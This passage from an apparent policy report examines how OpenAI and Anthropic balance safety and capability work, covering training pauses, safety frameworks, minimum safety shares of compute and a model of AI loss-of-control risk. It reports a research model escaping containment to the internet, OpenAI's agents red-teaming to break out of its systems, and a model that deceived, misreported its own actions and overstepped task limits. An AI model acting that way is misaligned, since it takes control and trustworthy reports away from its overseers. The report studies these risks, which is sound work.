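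The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model reached the internet from a restricted environment on 20 September (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, and the company repaired them before resuming training on 1 October. Outside evaluators had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

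A quick return to training could mean that the repairs were efficient or that commercial pressure was strong. The second pause suggests that the first was too short to find every important gap. It also suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop, since the September incident did much less damage than July's.

In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed the limits of its task. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI made the decision just before its developer conference, where it could have shown off the model. In 2024, when testers asked for more time with GPT-4o, the company refused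 to move a launch date it had chosen for publicity. This time the testers had found problems, and OpenAI could keep selling the previous version.

Meanwhile, OpenAI wound down its Atlas web browser and Sora and shifted resources to Codex, its coding agent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. The pauses are decent evidence that he meant it, at least in the weeks after an incident.

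### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and in late November it said it was moving over 100 more, including senior team leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The second group alone is about 2 percent of the workforce. These staff are moving from capability and product work to safety, the opposite of the diversion this report describes.

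The delay may have made it easier to lend pretraining specialists to safety work, since they have less to do two months before the main run than in the middle of it. How long they stay will be a better measure of the company's priorities than the transfer itself. If they all go back in January, Anthropic will have gained a few months of safety work from them, minus the time they spent learning it.

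The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one while testing continued. It still launched other products, announcing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*). Because these models had just come out, a six-week delay probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have a few months later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*).

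Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, but in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he named the Hugging Face incident as one of two things that had convinced him to slow down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. The two statements are compatible if he meant that no new event had triggered the November decision, but the delay was still partly a response to an earlier incident.

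In his September essay, Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a six-week delay would cost Anthropic as much as $1 billion and prevent a $100 billion loss. The delay would be worthwhile for society if the chance of that loss were above 1 percent. Anthropic could not pay for damage on that scale, so its own threshold would be higher.

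Another of Anthropic's measures reflects the disadvantage of acting alone. Amodei wants a law that would keep all companies from using a much more capable new model in capability research for its first 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the company's own measures as first steps. Anthropic also promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received all of it, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

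### Warnings, incidents and outside pressure

The July incident is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's August changes. OpenAI cited it, the pause followed directly, and the new monitoring covers the kind of work in which the incident occurred. Amodei said it also influenced Anthropic. Coxon, who thought both companies reckless, wrote that the incident had made agreements to slow down more viable.

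It is harder to find a direct effect of the resignations. OpenAI had already paused training before Coxon left. Amodei published his first essay within a week of Coxon's resignation, which was then driving public anxiety about AI, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That may have affected the timing. But Amodei gave other reasons, and he may well have been working on the essay already, since it ran to 3,800 words and contained a new company commitment.

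The Axios report cannot have caused Anthropic's delay. Business Today's article about the report already mentioned that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, several days before Amodei announced the details. The concerns behind the report could plausibly have influenced the decision, since staff would have raised them with managers long before they spoke to a journalist. Employees also have some bargaining power in a company that competes for researchers. Outsiders have almost no way to observe this kind of influence.

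Government pressure was mixed. The July incident led to a Senate investigation of OpenAI, as TechSpot noted. But President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" after Amodei's September essay and rejected new rules. Members of Congress demanded more oversight after the Axios report, but both companies had already slowed down by then. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public that autumn. Investors might have welcomed caution after a rival's accident or resented a delay, and there is no good evidence of which reaction was stronger.

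### Conditions that recur

| Case | Evidence | Authority of those warning | Cost of acting | Outside pressure | Prior harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's workforce, 1999–2002 | Staff numbers and expert judgement | Advisory | Low for hiring, high for moving the station date | Strong, in favour of the deadline | None since the Challenger accident in 1986 | Hiring resumed, deadline stayed |
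| Microsoft, Harris's warning | A specific flaw, by his account | None | A possible government contract | None while the warning was private | None from this flaw | No full repair before the attacks |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Official investigation of a hack | Advisory, but for a major customer | Delayed features | Strong, in favour of security | Repeated hacks | Large shift of engineers |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The July incident and tests of Astra | Executives could stop training | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Mixed | Yes, to another company | Pause and wider monitoring |
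| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test results | Head of safety systems, with leaders' support | A missed launch | Mixed | Earlier incidents with other models | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Faster progress and a rival's incident | Chief executive | At least six weeks | Mixed | Minor at Anthropic, worse at OpenAI | Delay, over 100 staff moved |
| Resignations, 2026 | Personal testimony | None after leaving | Rarely specified | Wide publicity for Coxon | Varied | No direct effect established |

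The most common condition is prior harm. Every large movement of resources in the table followed an actual accident or attack, though Anthropic reacted mainly to someone else's. Learning from a rival's accident is less harmful than waiting for one's own, and it may be the most realistic hope for companies that build similar systems, but it doesn't protect against a first accident that is catastrophic.

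The AI companies that slowed down also did so only for a limited time. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's delay is six weeks unless Amodei extends it. Some staff at these companies wanted to stop indefinitely, but none of the companies agreed. NASA also made a limited change when it hired people but kept its deadline. A warning is therefore more likely to succeed if it comes with a small, reversible first step than if it requires abandoning the project, provided the small step would help.

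Good evidence helped but was not enough. Harris says he could explain precisely how an attack would work, and Microsoft still left customers exposed. The authority of the person convinced seems to have mattered more, though this is partly true by definition, because only someone who controls resources can decide to move them. Outside pressure does not appear to be necessary. It was strong for Microsoft and contradictory for the AI companies, and at NASA it made things worse.

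The GPT-6.1 Astra case is the closest example of a warning that worked in time. OpenAI's testers found a fault before any customer used the model, compared it with a standard the company took seriously, and persuaded its leaders to give up a launch. But this happened two months after the Hugging Face incident, and nobody knows whether the same findings would have stopped the model in June.

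## Methods for ranking safety work against other projects

Leaders who take a warning seriously still have to decide how many resources to give safety work and which project to take them from. They can estimate how much good an extra chip or researcher would do on each project, or they can agree beforehand that a model with certain abilities must have certain safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that tie safeguards to abilities, and both allow themselves to do less if rivals go ahead.

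### Marginal comparison

The standard method in economics is to divide a resource so that the last unit does equal good in each use. If one more chip would do more good in safety work than in a product, the company should move chips from the product to safety work until the difference disappears.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. Safety work is worth 6√s if it gets s units, and a flagship project is worth 8√x if it gets x units. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since a team needs four times the compute to double its results. One more unit adds about 3/√s in value if it goes to safety work and about 4/√x if it goes to the flagship. Total value is highest when these gains are equal, which happens when x/s = (4/3)² = 16/9, so the best split is 36 units for safety and 64 for the flagship.

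That split is worth 100, compared with 80 for giving everything to the flagship and 60 for giving everything to safety. A leader who asks only which project matters more will correctly answer "the flagship", but will lose a fifth of the possible value by funding nothing else.

The method only works if the lab measures both kinds of value equally well. If its measurements capture only half of safety's value, leaders value safety work at 3√s instead of 6√s, and the same calculation gives safety about 12 units. Safety loses two-thirds of its compute because the ratio between the two compute allocations depends on the square of the ratio between the value coefficients.

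| Part of safety's value that leaders count | Compute for safety | True total value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 100 |
| Half | 12 | 96 |
| A quarter | 3.4 | 90 |
| A tenth | 0.6 | 84 |

At 12 units, the last unit of safety compute does twice as much good as the last unit in the flagship. The leaders calculate that the two do equal good, so they have no reason to look for a mistake. A company that would bear only a tenth of the harm from an accident could measure everything perfectly and still end up in the bottom row. The losses look small because the example assumes that harm grows gradually as safety work falls short. If the shortage led to a serious accident, the same error would do far more harm.

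Moving resources one unit at a time can also miss work that needs a minimum amount to succeed. Suppose the only useful safety experiment is worth 36 if it gets 30 units and nothing otherwise. A lab that starts with everything in the flagship loses 0.4 in value by moving a single unit and gains nothing, so it stops at a total value of 80. Moving 30 units at once would bring the total to about 103. For work like this, leaders have to compare whole plans rather than single-unit moves.

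The comparison also takes the 100 units as given, although a successful flagship may pay for more chips next year.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and time, often rank problems by three factors:

- **Importance:** the good done by solving 1 percent of the problem
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem solved by a 1 percent increase in resources
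- **Neglectedness:** the percentage increase in resources that comes from one added unit

Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per added unit. Marginal comparison needs the same number, but the three parts may be easier to estimate separately. Here is an invented case in which a company has one engineer to place:

| | Flagship launch | Monitoring of AI agents | Research on deception |
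|---|---|---|---|
| People already working on it | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Importance | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Tractability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Good done by the added engineer | 6 | 8 | 60 |

The launch is by far the most important of the three, but it already has so many staff that the engineer would add least there. Research on deception ranks first even though it is the hardest to make progress on. Its lead shrinks as more researchers join it. With ten researchers instead of five, the next person adds 10 percent to the staff rather than 20, and does half as much good if the other factors stay the same.

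Organisations sometimes mark projects from 0 to 10 on importance, neglectedness and tractability and add the marks, which can easily produce a misleading ranking. A project with 10 for importance, 10 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability scores 20 and ranks above a project with 6 for each, which scores 18, even though extra staff would achieve nothing on the first project. Multiplying the marks gives 0 and 216. Adding is correct only if each extra point on any factor stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as much, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

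Another error is to count neglectedness twice. One more person on deception would solve 2 percent of the problem, which is its tractability (0.1) times its neglectedness (20). An assessor who enters that 2 percent as tractability and multiplies by neglectedness again will rate deception research 75 times as highly as monitoring, instead of the correct 7.5 times.

Neglectedness also depends on which people the assessor counts. If 45 people at universities and other companies study the same kind of deception and publish their results, the engineer adds 2 percent to the total effort instead of 20. The good done falls to 6, the same as for the launch and less than for monitoring. A field may have almost no one working in it because capable people tried it and gave up, in which case low staffing is partly evidence of low tractability.

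Importance is the least reliable of the estimates. Two honest assessors could differ a hundredfold over how much harm a deceptive model might do, which would outweigh every other difference in the table. The method is therefore better for showing what people disagree about than for choosing between a launch and a safety project that score similarly.

### Capability thresholds

A company that uses capability thresholds decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. It does not have to quantify the benefit of safety work. When a model reaches a threshold, the company cannot go ahead without the safeguards, so the people who build them gain a claim on chips and staff. The launch team, which might otherwise compete with them for these resources, now depends on their work.

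One of the people who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was meant to make developers work urgently on reducing risks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, High and Critical. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was strengthening this standard. At the Critical level, it must also have such safeguards during development.

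According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, as soon as it could not rule out this level, rather than waiting until it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

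*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions rule out simply copying the rival's safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

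Anthropic's exception is broader. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force in May 2025, the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

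The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. They depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
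| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards has such a model or soon will | No promise to delay |

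The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation in which commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors'.

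That argument has a weakness when every company uses it. Suppose ten companies each add a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would barely change the total, yet together they create a risk of nearly 10 percent. Anthropic answers that the policy's recommendations should become rules for all developers.

### How the policies changed

Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite by saying that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

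OpenAI began its own rewrite in 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. The main changes since the start of 2025 are:

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels and dropped a promise to define tests for each safety level one level ahead | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
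| April 2025 | OpenAI set criteria for the risks it tracks and explained how it would respond to rivals | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and clearer guidance |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard had to withstand | The dangers at that level came mainly from public misuse or from AI sabotage, not from stolen models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaced its promise to hold back unsafe models with plans, recommendations and promises that depend on competitors | One company cannot control the total risk |
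| April 2026 | Anthropic stated that it might pause in other cases too | Clarification |
| July 2026 | Anthropic decided that its AI research threshold requires overall progress to speed up, not just to be faster than it would be without AI | Steady progress may simply continue at the same rate |
| August 2026 | OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework | Its models had reached or neared the old thresholds |

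In November OpenAI also published safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of being instructed to. It is unclear whether these rules are part of the rewritten framework.

Outside opinion on Anthropic's rewrite is divided. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both describe the text accurately. A company that would have broken the old promise under pressure has given up little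 by dropping it. But staff who oppose a launch can no longer point to that promise, and would first have to establish what competitors are doing.

### Where thresholds fail

A threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model crosses it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one, in a way that seems likely to keep accelerating. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to meet this second condition.

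*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how hard it was to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of a twofold speed-up in progress. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an unredacted Anthropic report. It thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

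On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Relying on forecasts is sensible, because benchmark results show faster progress only after it has happened. But Anthropic has kept some of the forecasts confidential, so outsiders cannot check the decision.

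After crossing the line, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. This was probably a choice and not a requirement of the policy, because OpenAI's models are close enough that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of being alone in the lead.

Thresholds also leave out dangers that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, which was in dispute after GPT-4o's tests. Requiring risks to be measurable makes the rules easier to apply, but it puts poorly understood dangers at the same disadvantage they had in the marginal comparison.

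A rule that requires safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold may also direct resources to safety work too late. If the safeguards take a year to build and a model is six months from the threshold, the company has to start before the rule applies or stop for six months afterwards. OpenAI prepared ahead of time in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology. Such a rule doesn't help safety work that has no link to a threshold, which is one argument for giving safety work a minimum share of resources.

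The policies also do not specify how much safety work should receive, so two companies could both comply while one spent ten times as much as the other. The Anthropic policy makes a senior official responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" without defining "sufficient". An earlier version specified using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, but Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework's sections on safeguards because they generally do not state how much assurance the safeguards must give.

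Safety tests can displace other safety work. Anthropic at first required a full assessment every three months, and found that this made teams run frequent tests instead of better ones. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has tried to fill some of these gaps with a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It hopes the list will help secure resources for work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". One goal was to build a system that found weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October, almost three months early, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A dated goal gives safety staff something to cite in a budget meeting even when no model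 is near a threshold. However, the company chooses the goals and grades itself, so it could favour ones it expects to meet.

### Priorities within safety research

Safety teams face the same choice among their own projects, where a widely admired method can draw people away from plainer work. Sparse autoencoders, for example, became one of the most prominent tools of interpretability research. These programs break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns, in the hope that people can recognise what each one represents.

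In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. They found that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property in the model's activity and also need little compute. Because of this and similar results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

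In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise matched the tool's results with simpler methods on several tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data. They did not rule out that it could be useful elsewhere. The two studies share some researchers, including Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent. A strong result from a simple method also weakens earlier evidence for the complicated one, because it shows that the task was easier than it looked.

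Nanda's team later made it a general rule to judge its work by measurable tasks on current models that stand in for important safety problems. He explained the rule in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The rule is a small-scale form of marginal comparison, since each method has to beat the best low-effort alternative on an important task.

The rule favours results that are easy to measure, and launches draw resources away from safety work partly because their results are easy to measure too. A deadline for results could similarly distort a team's priorities. Suppose a team backs only work that can pay off within 18 months. One project is certain to produce 50 units of value in that time, and another has a 10 percent chance of producing 1,000 in five years. The long project is worth twice as much on average, but the deadline excludes it. Such a deadline may still be reasonable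 if AI is advancing as fast as Anthropic expects, because an answer that takes five years could come after the systems it was meant to make safe. Distant benefits are also easy to exaggerate. To avoid either excluding valuable long projects or overrating them, a team could reserve some staff for long projects and ask them to state in advance which results would make them stop.

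## Minimum shares for safety and who should give up compute

A minimum share would guarantee safety work a set fraction of a company's compute or budget, which capability thresholds do not. It would also limit dilution, because the guaranteed amount would grow with the company, unlike the fixed block of compute in OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. But the extra chips would have to come from either customers or capability research, and researchers disagree about which.

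### Three proposals

Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share would cover salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" is broader than core safety work.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of all compute instead. Companies would use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if companies used all of it for capability research, and rise to 25 percent once the rule seemed to work. The group calls its ideas tentative and also considers other options, such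 as a temporary pause or a limit on each company's monthly risk. It is confident that strict limits would be right by the time AI can fully automate software engineering.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, proposes that experts define in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, rather than setting a fixed share for safety. One possible threshold is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that research and into either spreading existing AI more widely or making AI and society safer. The company could therefore put all of those resources into spreading existing AI and none into safety. Fist and colleagues do not think that automation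 justifies this intervention yet, but they want a plan ready.

The table applies the two numerical proposals to a lab with 100 units of compute. The assumptions are that the lab applies Bengio's one-third share to research compute and keeps its total research compute the same.

| | Capability research | Safety | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| A third of research compute for safety | 37 | 18 | 45 |
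| AI Futures Project's full minimums | At most 5 | At least 25 | At least 70 |

Capability research loses compute in both cases, and under the full minimums customers gain compute as well as safety research. The change would be large for a real company. A quarter of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would be about $2.2 billion, roughly six times what its safety research seems to have used.

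### The EU code and the White House accord

Neither of the main official texts on how AI companies should manage risk sets a minimum share for safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to fund safety work. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that the chapter on safety and security would apply to only 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

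The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise "appropriate resources" for the people who manage systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. These resources include staff, money, information and computing power, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. Signatories also promise enough resources to track and report serious incidents, in proportion to their severity.

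This duty depends on need, so it can be stricter or looser than a fixed share. Suppose testers find 40 possible faults in a model and the company has staff to investigate only ten. The company might be in breach even if it gives safety 25 percent of its compute, while a company that gives safety 3 percent but investigates every fault might comply. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers set their own level of acceptable risk. A company that accepts more risk can argue that it needs fewer safety staff. The duty also does little for research on dangers that no current model poses.

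Signatories to the code must keep a record of their key decisions about systemic risk and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. That record might show that executives had refused a safety team more staff, but the code does not require companies to report how they divide their compute. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying law was due to begin in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

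The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes less far. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

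- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method. Gan notes that it also sets no amount of compute for safety research and does not specify whether that compute should come from customers or capability research. The companies accept that some of their promises may later become law.

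The new checks could take resources from safety research. If a company moved 10 of its 60 safety researchers into the internal checking team, it would meet that part of the accord but do a sixth less safety research. Trump also backed rapid expansion of data centres at the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Without a minimum, that expansion makes it more likely that safety's share of compute will shrink.

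### Gan's model of one lab

Gan asks who should give up compute for extra safety work when a regulator wants to lower the risk of disaster without too much loss to customers. Disaster here means that humans permanently lose control of AI. The model covers a single lab from when AI fully automates coding to when it beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed.

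The lab divides its compute into three shares, x for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers:

x + s + i = 1

Capability, F, starts at 0 and ends at 1. It grows at this rate:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research with the lab's current model, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, a lab with half as much research compute still advances at 71 percent of the speed.

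Safety knowledge, S, grows separately:

dS/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)] per month

At the starting safety share of 5 percent, half of a lab's learning comes from watching its models in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half doubles each time the safety share quadruples. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore increases total learning by only about a fifth.

Both quantities enter the hazard, λ, which is the monthly rate at which a disaster becomes likely if none has happened yet:

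λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of spending time at a given level of capability, when a model has repeated chances to escape control. The term k(F) is the danger of each advance, which is the same whether the lab advances quickly or slowly. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves all later hazard. At the starting share, the lab needs about eight months to achieve that increase. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

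### What slowing research does

Suppose the lab starts from the baseline split of 50 percent for research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers, and halves the research share to 25 percent. Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so the lab works at 0.71 times full speed. Compute doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every 12. On a convenient scale, a lab at full speed has done 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research by month 18. The slower lab finishes the same research when a full-speed lab would have done 1.83/0.71 = 2.59 units. That happens when 2^(t/12) = 3.59, at month 22.1.

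Halving capability research therefore delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Slowing capability research gives safety research more time, but it also lengthens the exposure at each dangerous level. The net effect on risk depends on how productive safety research is. If it were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself increase the risk. Customers also wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

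### What customers can pay for

Taking compute from customers instead leaves every capability on its original date. Gan limits the cost to 11.5 percent of the value of the services that customers would have received over the 18 months, equivalent to about two months of average service. Value rises with the square root of compute, so customers can lose 22 percent of their chips within that limit:

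√(35.2/45) = 0.885, a loss of 11.5 percent

Customers' share of compute falls from 45 percent to 35.2 percent, and safety's share rises from 5 percent to 14.8 percent. Safety researchers then have almost three times as much compute and learn 36 percent faster. The modelled probability of disaster falls from 75 percent to about 58 percent.

Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it further at the same cost to customers:

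| Timing | Safety's share of compute | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent throughout | 75 percent |
| Constant share | 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent |
| One change | 25.8 percent, then 5 percent once capability reaches 0.3 | 52 percent |
| Gradual reduction | More than a third at first, falling to 5 percent when capability reaches 0.5 | 51 percent |

Safety knowledge gained early can do more to reduce danger because more of the danger is still ahead. A given share of compute is also fewer chips at the start, when the lab is smaller, so customers lose less. A rule that changes the share only once achieves most of the benefit, and a simple rule is easier to write into law.

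The AI Futures Project disagrees about timing and would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and stronger AI can help with safety research. It worries that a constant minimum share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, safety research is equally productive throughout and lessons from weak models apply equally well to strong ones. Early spending on safety remains better in the model even if productivity triples over the period, but waiting could be better if productivity rose much more or if lessons from weak models stopped applying to stronger ones.

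### The 63.5 percent threshold

Gan starts with the lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 14.8 percent to safety and 35.2 percent to customers, and compares whether capability research or customers could give up more compute for safety with less loss. Moving one percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days.

| Who gives up one percentage point | Fall in total hazard, H | Services lost, in index units | Fall in hazard per unit lost |
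|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if its chips cannot later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the percentage point of compute from research rather than from customers lowers the hazard by 25 percent more, because it delays the end of the research and gives safety knowledge more time to grow. How much customers lose from the delay depends on whether the research chips can serve them afterwards. If all the chips can, the customers' share would rise to 95 percent when the research ends, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If the chips suit only training, the customers' share would stay at 45 percent and they would lose much less.

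Customers and capability research are equally good sources of extra safety compute when customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after capability research ends. The extra compute should come from customers if they could use 80 percent, but also from capability research if they could use only 55 percent.

That threshold applies to a lab with a research share of 50 percent. At a higher share, losing one percentage point causes less delay because it is a smaller part of the research effort. At a research share of 65 percent, the threshold rises to 97.4 percent, which is more than customers could ever use while safety keeps its 5 percent. Above a research share of about 64 percent, capability research should therefore be the one to give up compute, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

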